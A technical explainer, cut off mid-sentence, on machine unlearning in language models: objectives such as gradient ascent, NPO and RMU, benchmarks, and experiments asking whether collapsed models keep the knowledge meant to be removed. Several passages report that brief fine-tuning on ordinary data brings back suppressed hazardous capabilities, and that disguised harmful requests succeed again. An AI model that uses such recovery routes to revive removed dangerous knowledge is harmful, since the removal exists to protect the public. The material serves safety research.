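# Does wrecking a language model's general performance remove the knowledge it was meant to lose?

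## How knowledge is taken out of a language model, and why the rest of the model suffers

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In language models, the programs behind chatbots, the target may be a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted novel, or technical material that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining without the documents that contain the knowledge would solve the problem, but retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper ways to edit the existing model.

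Edits meant to remove knowledge from a language model tend to damage its other abilities too. The model may get worse at answering ordinary questions, and stronger edits may leave it unable to produce sensible text. Researchers disagree about whether this damage shows that the knowledge is gone. The answer depends partly on how a model stores facts.

### Weights, loss and one fact about France

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The model's weights, a very long list of numbers, determine how it turns input into output, and it contains no table of capitals that someone could open and correct.

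A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer receives lists of numbers that represent the text so far (the activations), transforms them and passes them on. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one word's position to another's, and then a block of simple units, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the result at each position. Each MLP unit, or neuron, responds to some pattern in its input and adds something to the output. The models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) are small, with 254 million weights in 16 layers, and 32 attention heads and 4,096 MLP neurons per layer.

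Factual knowledge seems to be stored mainly in the MLPs, so Sondej and Yang (2025) edit only those blocks in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. But a fact need not have its own neuron. One element of the activations can help encode several patterns, and one pattern (roughly, "the name of a capital goes here") can be used for hundreds of facts. A pattern used for both the target knowledge and much else is a shared representation.

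Training sets the weights. The trainer feeds the model a text and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted it. For the Paris fact the loss is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital of France is}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability the model assigns. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1. At 0.01 it is 4.6, and as the probability approaches zero the loss grows without limit. The trainer then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces the model. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, run for a short while on a smaller and chosen set of texts, from weights that already work. Most unlearning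 methods are fine-tuning with an unusual objective.

### What to lose and what to keep

To make a model unlearn something, researchers have to supply examples of it, called the forget set. They also use a retain set, which holds examples on which the model should perform as before. General performance is how well the model does on material unrelated to what it should forget. Researchers measure it by the loss or accuracy on the retain set, or by a broad test such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Disruption is any drop in general performance that unlearning causes, and collapse is disruption so large that the model fails at nearly everything.

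Choosing the forget set is hard. For example, someone who asks a developer to make a model stop reproducing a song cannot list every page that quotes it. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) found in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that the choice of forget data affects both what a model can unlearn and what else the process damages.

Most experiments avoid this difficulty by using a ready-made test set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides 20 question-and-answer pairs for each of 200 invented authors. The task is to fine-tune a model on these pairs and then make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) targets BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and applies six criteria, ranging from verbatim copying to performance after a series of removal requests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) consists of multiple-choice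 questions (3,668 in the published version) that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.

### Four objectives

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It takes the ordinary loss on the forget set and climbs where training would descend. As a quantity to minimise,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the unwanted answer, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ the average over the forget set $F$. Minimising this pushes the probability of "Paris" towards zero.

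Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set $R$, in the hope of holding everything else in place. With $L$ for the average loss over a set,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -L(F,\theta) + L(R,\theta).$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They started from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones:

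$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive number the experimenter picks. The loss compares the current probability of "Paris" with the original one, and it cannot fall below zero.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, ignores the output and works on the activations at one chosen layer:

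$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2 .$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation vector at token $t$ in the model under treatment, and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same vector in the original model. $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the retain set. The activations on forget text turn into a large, meaningless vector that later layers cannot process, while those on retain text stay roughly where they were.

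On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, RMU cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, although scores in two subjects close to the target, virology and computer security, dropped sharply. LLMU, a competing method in the same comparison, lowered MMLU to 44.7% and conversational quality from 7.33 to 1.00, the bottom of a ten-point scale, yet the model still answered 59.5% of the biology questions correctly. A model can therefore lose a lot of general performance and hardly any of the knowledge it was meant to lose. RMU has remained a standard point of comparison, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) measures its own method against it on WMDP and MMLU.

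### Why gradient ascent runs away

In ordinary training, the weight updates shrink as the model learns. For a simple classifier with input $x$, the gradient on the weights for the right answer has size $(1-p)\lVert x\rVert$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer, so the gradient vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the gradient, which drives $p$ toward 0 and the factor $(1-p)$ toward 1. Each step therefore still moves the weights by a nearly constant amount long after a right answer such as "Paris" has become very unlikely. Because the loss has no upper bound, the process has no natural stopping point.

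NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}},$$

which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was. With $\beta = 1$, an answer whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value gets a weight of about 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Lee, Huang and colleagues used in MUSE, the weight would still be about 0.77, so the brake is gentle and bites only after a much larger fall. (Long answers get there more easily, since their probability is a product over many tokens.) Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple logistic model that, when the forget examples overlap little, gradient ascent moves away from the starting weights in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves away only with the logarithm of that number. Doubling the steps doubles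 the distance in one case and adds a roughly fixed increment in the other. The theorem does not cover language models, but the experiments on TOFU went the same way.

In those experiments, gradient ascent alone drove general performance to zero within a short run. Forget quality, TOFU's measure of how closely a model's behaviour on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model never trained on them, rose briefly and then dropped too. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, it peaked at the sixth step. Collapse makes forgetting worse by this measure because a collapsed model produces gibberish, while a model never trained on an author still writes sentences.

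Training on a retain set helps preserve general performance but doesn't guarantee it. Maini and colleagues saw gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even from methods that also trained on retain data, including an answer about an author's career that ended in "running running running". Adding a retain term to NPO improved both forgetting and general performance. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence structure while the NPO term removes specific facts.

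### Why neighbouring facts go too

A step aimed at one fact can affect others because there are many ways to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". The model could lose the link between France and Paris, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of following "is" with an answer. Nothing in gradient ascent limits the change to the first of these. Sondej and Yang compared the weight change for unlearning the Paris fact with the one for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and found a similarity of 84%. That is high for a fact that was not a target, though it is a predictor of spillover rather than a count of lost answers. *RepSelect* (2026) repeats the example and adds that facts of another type, such as "water contains hydrogen", overlap by only 7–10%. German and Spanish translations of the Paris sentence overlap by about 50%, and the Russian one only weakly. The update can therefore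 affect the Madrid fact more than the Paris fact in another language, which suggests that it acts largely on wording and sentence form.

Until recently, the idea that shared representations cause the damage rested on indirect evidence of this sort. Wybitul and colleagues tested it by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six models on English Wikipedia and, for a varying share of the training steps, let biology articles update only a small part of each layer: one attention head and 64 MLP neurons. Increasing that share made the model's handling of biology more separate from everything else. They then used three methods to make all six models unlearn biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much general performance as the most entangled one under RMU and under a variant of gradient ascent.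 Under the third method, which pushes the weights away from their old values, the advantage was only 1.3 times, and the error margins overlapped. The unusual training may also have changed other things about the models, so the result supports sharing as one cause of the damage but doesn't rule out others.

### What a low score can mean

A model that no longer completes the sentence with "Paris" may be refusing to answer, suppressing the fact, or missing the knowledge altogether. One of the baselines in TOFU trains a model to refuse with some version of "I do not know the answer", which changes little besides the reply. A suppressed fact is still in the weights, so a rephrased question or a little fine-tuning can bring it out. All three cases can produce the same score on a fixed list of questions. So can a collapsed model, because a model that can no longer read four-choice questions will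 still get about a quarter of them right by chance.

Recent surveys also distinguish suppressing knowledge from removing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses three grades and puts most gradient-based methods in the lowest, suppression of behaviour. In the middle grade, the internal representations are weaker but partly recoverable. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal. A 2024 post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, had already described the techniques its author tested as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

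Removal therefore needs a standard outside the score. The usual one is a never-trained model, which goes through the same training without the target material (papers often call it an oracle). Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write the requirement as

$$\text{Dist}\left(P(\Theta'),\,P(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\right) \le \tau ,$$

where $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_{D\setminus F}$ is a model trained on all the data $D$ except the forget set, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. The comparison runs between probability distributions $P$ because two training runs on the same data do not give identical weights. On this standard the lowest possible score is the wrong goal. If a developer deletes one article that mentions the capital of France, the never-trained model still answers "Paris", having read it in thousands of other places, and a correctly unlearned model should do so too.

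An altered model can be compared with one that never learned the material by its outputs or by its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, fine-tuned models until their outputs matched those of such a model almost perfectly, yet the altered models still relearned the lost material much faster. By a definition based only on behaviour, these models would have lost the knowledge. Under a stricter definition, knowledge is removed only if the weights make it no easier to relearn than the weights of a model that never learned it. The natural check is a relearning test, which trains the model briefly to see whether the knowledge returns, though researchers disagree about how much a return proves.

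Researchers also disagree about what "unlearning" means. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for deleting the influence of a precisely listed part of the training data, and to use terms such as suppression, editing or refusal for everything else. By their definition, WMDP does not test unlearning, because it measures whether a capability drops and lists no training documents to delete. They acknowledge that a company may only need its model to stop outputting the knowledge, and that nobody can retrain a frontier model for every experiment, but they argue that a less demanding goal should have its own name. Lee, Foote and colleagues use the word more broadly, for removing a capability that the forget set only illustrates, as does much of the work on hazardous knowledge. This broader usage helps when no one can list the documents that taught a model a dangerous skill. It does no harm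 as long as "removal" keeps its stricter meaning, which both groups measure by comparison with a model never trained on the material to be forgotten.

### Three readings of the damage

On one view, a collapse in general performance usually hides knowledge rather than removing it. The model can no longer produce the answer, or much of anything, but the weights that carry the fact survive, and the model can produce it again after a modest repair. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) takes this view.

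The opposing view is that enough damage does remove knowledge if it reaches deep into the weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues shrink a model's weights and add random noise, then rebuild its general performance by training it to imitate a copy that has undergone unlearning. The more noise they add, the harder it is to bring back the unwanted capability, and the more computing the rebuilding takes.

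Sondej and Yang treat damage to the rest of the model as a sign that removal missed its target. If an update breaks what the model knows about capitals in general, it has mainly changed shared representations, which later training on almost any related text can restore. The specific link between France and Paris may still be intact.

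## The view that a collapsed model has usually kept the knowledge

To state a fact, a language model has to take in the question, retrieve the fact, carry it through the later layers and turn it into words. It uses most of the same machinery to answer every other question. If unlearning breaks a part that all questions share, the model will get nearly everything wrong, including questions about the forget set, even if the weights that hold the targeted facts have barely changed. On this view, a collapse is poor evidence of removal, because the model would fail those questions whether or not it still had the knowledge.

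*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models put through too much unlearning ignored every word of the prompt and produced nonsense whatever the question. It proposes that this happens because the unlearning loss penalises whole sentences. In "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only the name and "killed" bear on the target, but the training also weakens the model's use of "when", "did" and "get". This is consistent with a model that still has the knowledge but can't access it, though it doesn't show that any knowledge survived. Finding that out requires repairing the model.

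### Breaking a model and repairing it

The main evidence for this view comes from the repair experiments in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. The paper mostly uses two open models, Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The forget set was arXiv abstracts and GitHub code for Yi-6B, and mathematics problems for Qwen.

They compared six methods on Yi-6B. Three use gradient ascent, either alone, with ordinary training on the retain set (gradient difference), or with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set (a KL penalty). Two use NPO, with and without the same penalty. The sixth, random labels, trains the model to predict random tokens in place of the real ones. Some runs handled a single removal request, and others handled 6, 50 or 100 in a row, each starting from the model left by the previous request. The learning rate, which scales every weight update, ranged from $3\times10^{-6}$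 to $3\times10^{-5}$ in the main runs.

After unlearning came a relearning test. The researchers fine-tuned the altered model briefly on the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text, and never on the full original training data. If $E$ is the score on some task, and $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning, forgetting counts as reversible when

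$$E(\theta_u) \ll E(\theta_r) \approx E(\theta_0)$$

and as irreversible when

$$E(\theta_u) \approx E(\theta_r) \ll E(\theta_0).$$

Reversible and irreversible forgetting can each be catastrophic, meaning the model collapses, or non-catastrophic, which makes four regimes. After reversible catastrophic forgetting the model recovers, and after irreversible catastrophic forgetting it stays broken. In reversible non-catastrophic forgetting, the model recovers from a modest loss. Developers want irreversible non-catastrophic forgetting, in which the model permanently loses the target knowledge but otherwise still works. The definitions set no numerical cut-offs.

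Single unlearning requests produced mild, reversible losses in performance. For example, gradient ascent at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ lowered Yi-6B's accuracy (the share of tokens in a text that the model predicts correctly) from 78.9% to 65.4% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 54.0% on the retain set. Relearning brought accuracy back to 76.6% and 65.2%, respectively. The collapses came with repeated requests.

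### Eleven collapsed runs

The table shows four of the methods after 100 requests, each at two learning rates. The researchers repaired all of these models with the forget set.

| Method | Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning, then after relearning (%) | Retain accuracy after unlearning, then after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1, then 80.0 | 6.2, then 65.0 |
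| Gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0, then 2.1 | 0.0, then 1.8 |
| Gradient difference | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 3.6, then 81.2 | 3.1, then 65.1 |
| Gradient difference | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 9.7, then 2.2 | 2.3, then 2.6 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1, then 81.1 | 6.2, then 64.8 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 9.0, then 1.7 | 6.2, then 1.6 |
| Random labels | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.1, then 80.8 | 0.4, then 65.3 |
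| Random labels | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0, then 4.3 | 0.0, then 2.8 |

Three more runs, at $3\times10^{-6}$, also fell below 20% on the retain set, and all three recovered. That makes 11 collapsed runs on Yi-6B, of which 7 recovered and 4 didn't. (The paper's two tables disagree about a few of the runs, but either one gives the same count.)

The collapsed scores don't predict which models will recover. After unlearning, the two runs with a KL penalty had almost the same accuracy on the forget set (9.0% and 9.1%) and identical accuracy on the retain set (6.2%). Both scored 19.6% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, and zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Yet one then recovered almost completely and the other not at all. No cut-off on retain accuracy would separate the models that recover from those that don't, because a model at 0.4% recovered while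 one at 6.2% did not.

Less damaged models did not always recover better. NPO at the high learning rate left retain accuracy at 37.9%, far higher than in any of the collapsed runs, but relearning raised it only to 45.6%. Seven models that had scored much worse before relearning ended up near 65%.

The repair method, relearning, may be partly responsible for the four failures. At the high learning rate with only six requests, gradient difference left Yi-6B almost intact, with 77.0% on the forget set and 64.0% on the retain set. Relearning then lowered those scores to 61.6% and 54.4%, and its GSM8K score fell from 37.8% to 7.3%. Since relearning damaged a nearly intact model, its failure to revive a collapsed one is weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone. A gentler repair might have revived some of the four.

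Other models followed the same pattern. Gradient ascent with a learning rate of $6\times10^{-6}$ cut Llama-3-8B's forget accuracy to 0.4%, and relearning brought it back to 76.5%, close to its original level. At $5\times10^{-5}$, accuracy fell to zero and relearning raised it to only 0.02%. Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-3B also recovered only at the lower rate.

Recovery was less common in the mathematics runs. Of 12 runs on Qwen-2.5-7B, 10 fell from 80.1% on GSM8K to below 2%, and only 4 of those recovered. After 100 requests at $5\times10^{-6}$, the model could not be recovered with any of the three methods tested, although every collapsed Yi-6B model had recovered at that setting. The share of collapses that reverse depends heavily on the settings and tasks the researchers chose, so 7 out of 11 is not a rate for unlearning in general.

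### Measuring the damage before the repair

Since the scores don't separate the two kinds of collapse, the researchers also compared activations. They fed the same texts to the original and the altered model and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. For each layer they took the two main directions in the original model's activations and measured how far the average activation had moved along each. The mean PCA distance averages this movement over all $L$ layers:

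$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\Delta_{i,1}^2+\Delta_{i,2}^2},$$

where $\Delta_{i,1}$ and $\Delta_{i,2}$ are the changes in layer $i$ along the first and second direction.

For gradient ascent on Yi-6B with 100 requests, the distance on forget-set text, averaged over four runs with the requests in different orders, was 9.6 at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, 11.5 at $5\times10^{-6}$ and 133.2 at $3\times10^{-5}$. The runs varied a lot, but the 95% intervals for the two higher rates (roughly 2 to 21 and 60 to 206) don't overlap. Relearning reduced the first two distances to about 2 but left the third at 104.6, so the distance identifies the irreversible case before anyone attempts a repair. At the highest rate, the distance was nearly as large on retain-set text (121.5), which means the drift affected the whole model rather than mainly the target.

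The proposed explanation is that a small weight change, especially near the output, can wreck a model's predictions while barely changing the activations in earlier layers. Larger changes in many layers compound as the signal passes through the network, and brief training can't restore the original activations. The derivation uses a simplified network, so it gives an intuition about language models rather than a proof.

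No distance threshold predicts recovery across models. Yi-6B recovered from 31.7 in one run and Qwen3-14B from 40.4, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not recover from 33.9. The same Llama model recovered fully from 2.6 after gradient ascent and only partly from 1.3 after NPO. The distance is therefore useful only when compared with other runs of the same model and method that someone has already tried to repair. In the three Yi-6B settings, the learning rate separates the outcomes just as well, and a developer already knows it. The distance would help an outside inspector more, provided the inspector also had the original model.

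### What the forget set can teach

The main weakness of these experiments is that most of the repairs used the forget set. A model that predicts a text well after training on it may have learned it again from scratch. A held-out facts test, which scores only forgotten facts that the repair didn't include, would avoid this problem, but these experiments didn't use one.

New learning is a much worse explanation for the return of general performance. After gradient ascent at $5\times10^{-6}$, Yi-6B scored zero on GSM8K and 19.6% on CommonsenseQA. Relearning on abstracts and code raised these scores to 39.9% and 70.2%, compared with 39.6% and 73.1% for the original model. Brief training on abstracts and code is very unlikely to teach a model school arithmetic and common sense to nearly its old level, so those abilities must have survived the collapse in some form.

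It is harder to tell whether the target knowledge survived, because forget accuracy mostly measures a general ability to predict scientific prose or code. The abstracts and code came from *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Yao, Chien and colleagues, 2024), which also measured how well a model predicts similar documents it has never seen. On arXiv papers, the original model got 69.02% of tokens right in the forget set and 68.98% in unseen papers. On GitHub code, the figures were 80.65% and 72.91%. Having read those particular documents therefore adds only a few points at most. When forget accuracy climbs from 9% back to 80%, nearly all of the climb could be the general ability returning.

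*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* includes one comparison of repair with and without the forget set. It starts from a Yi-6B model after gradient ascent had reduced its forget accuracy to zero. Rewording the prompts or compressing the weights did not raise that accuracy, but further training did, even on text unrelated to the forget set. The table gives forget accuracy after each repair and the amount of training data relative to the size of the forget set.

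| Amount of data | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) | Unrelated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Relearning the forgotten documents can't explain the last column, because the model never saw them during that repair. But the 65.7% is lower than we would expect, judging by Yao's unseen documents, from a model that had never read the forget set. It shows that the model kept the ability to predict this kind of text, but the model may still have lost everything specific to those documents. The comparison doesn't include a model that was never trained on them, which would have settled the question.

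It is not obvious why unrelated text should repair anything, but *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a clue from much simpler networks that compute logical clauses. In these networks, erased clauses could come back after fine-tuning on other clauses. The weight change from the erasure and the weight change from the later fine-tuning lay almost entirely along the same line. The fine-tuning had mostly undone the erasure, though nothing in its data concerned the erased clause.

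The amount and type of repair data also matter for irreversible non-catastrophic forgetting, the outcome developers want. The main experiments never produced it, and a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The researchers then tried a version of gradient difference that edits only the most influential weights, and repaired the model with half of the retain set. Forget accuracy had fallen from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9%, while retain accuracy had fallen from 65.5% to 55.9% and recovered to 58.3%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to be cautious, because in the table above a small amount of retain data also did little for a model that a larger amount largely restored.

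### Repair with general data

A better test of whether knowledge survives would measure specific facts and repair the model with data that doesn't contain them. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, ran something close to this test on the news part of MUSE, where a Llama-2 model is first trained on a set of BBC articles and then trained to forget some of them. The method keeps a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights and penalises each step for moving the model's predictions on general web text away from those of the average.

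Before unlearning, the model scored 40.0% on MMLU and 64.2 out of 100 on questions about the news articles it was meant to forget, measured by overlap with the correct answers. In the run that Klochkov repaired, unlearning had lowered the question score to 40.2, not far above the 33.1 of a model never trained on the articles, but it had also lowered MMLU to 33.2%. Klochkov then fine-tuned the model on Magpie-Pro, a general collection of instructions and answers that is unlikely to contain the articles. MMLU rose to 40.8% and the question score to 58.1, so about three-quarters of the lost knowledge came back.

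Instruction data teaches a model to answer questions, so it might have raised the score without reviving any facts. Klochkov didn't rule this out by giving a never-trained model the same instruction data. The articles the model was supposed to remember offer a partial check. If the instruction data had simply made the model better at questions about news, the score on those articles should also have risen a good deal. It rose from 51.6 to 53.8, while the score on the forgotten articles rose by 17.9 points. The remembered articles had less room to improve (they began at 55.2), but a gap this large is hard to explain by answering style alone.

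The recitation score rose only from 12.3 to 14.3, still below the never-trained model's 21.8. This repair brought back the facts but not the exact wording. The damage was also well short of a collapse. In a longer run, which lowered MMLU to 19.5%, the model answered a question about three German nuclear plants with nonsense that still contained the name of one of them, Neckarwestheim.

A second case begins with much broader damage, and the damage is deliberate. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, don't list what a model should forget. They choose one field to keep, such as medicine, and suppress everything else. The model generates text of its own, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards giving every token the same probability, while ordinary training on a retain set $R$ preserves the chosen field:

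$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. When medicine was the field to keep, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's accuracy on medical questions fell only from 50.6% to 47.5%. GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.3% to 0.4%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, about the level of guessing. The success rate of harmful requests disguised to get past the model's refusals fell from 29.2% to 0.3%.

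When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned a model treated this way on 400 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set, the success rate of harmful requests rose to about 40%. They conclude the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them. The 400 ordinary instructions could hardly have taught the model those capabilities, since a model with random starting weights failed to learn even basic language from the whole medical or mathematical retain set.

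The success rate counts answers that a judge model rates as unsafe, whether or not they are correct. The result therefore shows that the model could again write harmful replies, but not how much hazardous knowledge those replies contained. Some of the 40% may also reflect weaker refusals, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken them by itself. Medical training without unlearning raised the success of disguised requests on one of the Llama models from 18.1% to 60.3%. Klochkov's experiment is better evidence about facts, and the one by Sasaki and colleagues is better evidence about how little general data it can take to bring back harmful replies in a model that had seemed to stop giving them.

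### Forgetting that reverses itself

Recall can also collapse and return without any separate repair. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary fine-tuning, not unlearning. They taught a small model facts, such as hometowns and employers, about two groups of invented people, A and B. They drew group A's answers from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of the A facts collapsed early, partly returned as the model learned about the new people, and later declined slowly. The second stage included no A facts, so the return can't be new learning.

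A stripped-down model of memory explains the collapse. Each fact $i$ has a key, the pattern that the model uses to look it up:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where all facts share $\mu$, each has its own $e_i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much they share. As the model learns the new facts, the internal representation $h_a$ of an old fact changes at a rate of roughly

$$\dot{h}_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B,$$

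where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together towards the new answers and keep their positions relative to one another. At the bottom of the collapse, most A facts in this simplified model still ranked their correct answer first among the answers in A's half. Once the new facts have patterns of their own, the common shift gets in their way, and training withdraws it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from the outputs of the small language model, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

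They found similar results in OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on real text, where fine-tuning on new facts also made recall of old ones collapse. Removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Training alone brought the old facts back only when the new ones concerned invented people with random answers. When the new facts concerned real products, recall kept falling, even though the edit showed that most of the old facts were still there. A model can therefore still hold knowledge that further training fails to recover, which is a reason for caution about the "irreversible" runs on Yi-6B.

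The old facts in these experiments, however, correspond to the retain set, which unlearning damages by accident, whereas it directly targets the facts in the forget set. Palit and colleagues also found changes specific to individual facts, which built up slowly and caused the lasting decline. An unlearning method that made enough of these changes could destroy the knowledge it targets even while the rest of the model's knowledge was only temporarily inaccessible.

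## The view that enough damage does remove knowledge

Replacing every weight in a language model with a random number removes all of its knowledge, because it returns the model to an untrained state. It also makes the model useless until someone trains it again. The practical question is how much of this damage it takes to remove one chosen piece of knowledge, and how much training it then takes to rebuild the rest of the model.

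The main experiments on this come from Lee and colleagues in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained their own small models, so they could also train a version that never saw the unwanted material. In the language task, they trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove its Korean. They trained the comparison model on only the English. In the arithmetic task, they trained a model with 300 million weights on all four operations, then tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

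### Matching outputs with undamaged weights

The first experiment did no damage at all. Lee and colleagues took the model that knew Korean and trained it to copy the never-trained model's predictions on both languages. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the never-trained model gives to token $v$ as the next one, and $q(v)$ is the probability from the model that is learning to copy it. The divergence is zero only when the two agree on every token. Researchers call this kind of training distillation, with a teacher that supplies the predictions and a student that learns to match them.

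The divergence fell almost to zero, so the student behaved as if it had never learned Korean. A second student, started from random weights, learned to copy the same teacher about equally well. Lee and colleagues then trained both students and the teacher on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They repeated this at ten learning rates and, at each point in the run, used the result from whichever rate had recovered the most Korean.

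The student that had once known Korean regained it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it at about the teacher's pace. The arithmetic task gave the same pattern. All three models had made nearly identical predictions before the test, so the head start must have been in the weights. Training a model on signals that contain none of the unwanted skill therefore does little to remove that skill if the model starts from its old weights.

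### Starting again from random weights

A developer who had a never-trained model would just use it, so the second experiment replaced that teacher with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues used gradient difference, RMU and a third method, maximum entropy (MaxEnt), which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probability for every token. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss from guessing evenly across the whole vocabulary, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In arithmetic, MaxEnt cut accuracy from 86.8% to 1.3% on multiplication and division, and from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction.

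These unlearned models relearned the lost skill quickly. Students trained from random weights to copy them relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on data with the unwanted material filtered out. The distillation text still included Korean, but this did little harm because the students learned from the teacher's predictions, which held almost no information about the language. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

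The weakest result came from RMU on the arithmetic task. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, which it was meant to fail, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, which it was meant to solve. Its student relearned multiplication and division more slowly than the teacher did, but faster than the students of better teachers. The student started from random weights, so it had probably learned some of the unwanted skill from the teacher's predictions.

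Unwanted knowledge can reach the student even when the distillation text never mentions it. In an AI Alignment Forum discussion of their work, Lee and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories. They removed the unwanted stories from the distillation text but used a teacher that still had the knowledge, and the student still learned it. They illustrate the problem with a company that has data centres in two places, one of them secret. A harmless sentence names only the public site, but a teacher with information about both sites gives both a high probability at that point in the sentence, so the student learns both. Filtering the distillation text worked better in the language task, where wanted and unwanted text look nothing alike.

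### Damage by degrees

Distilling into random weights took about as much computing as training a model from the beginning. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It begins with a model after ordinary unlearning, damages a copy of it by a chosen amount, and then repairs the copy by distillation from the undamaged one. The damage follows the formula

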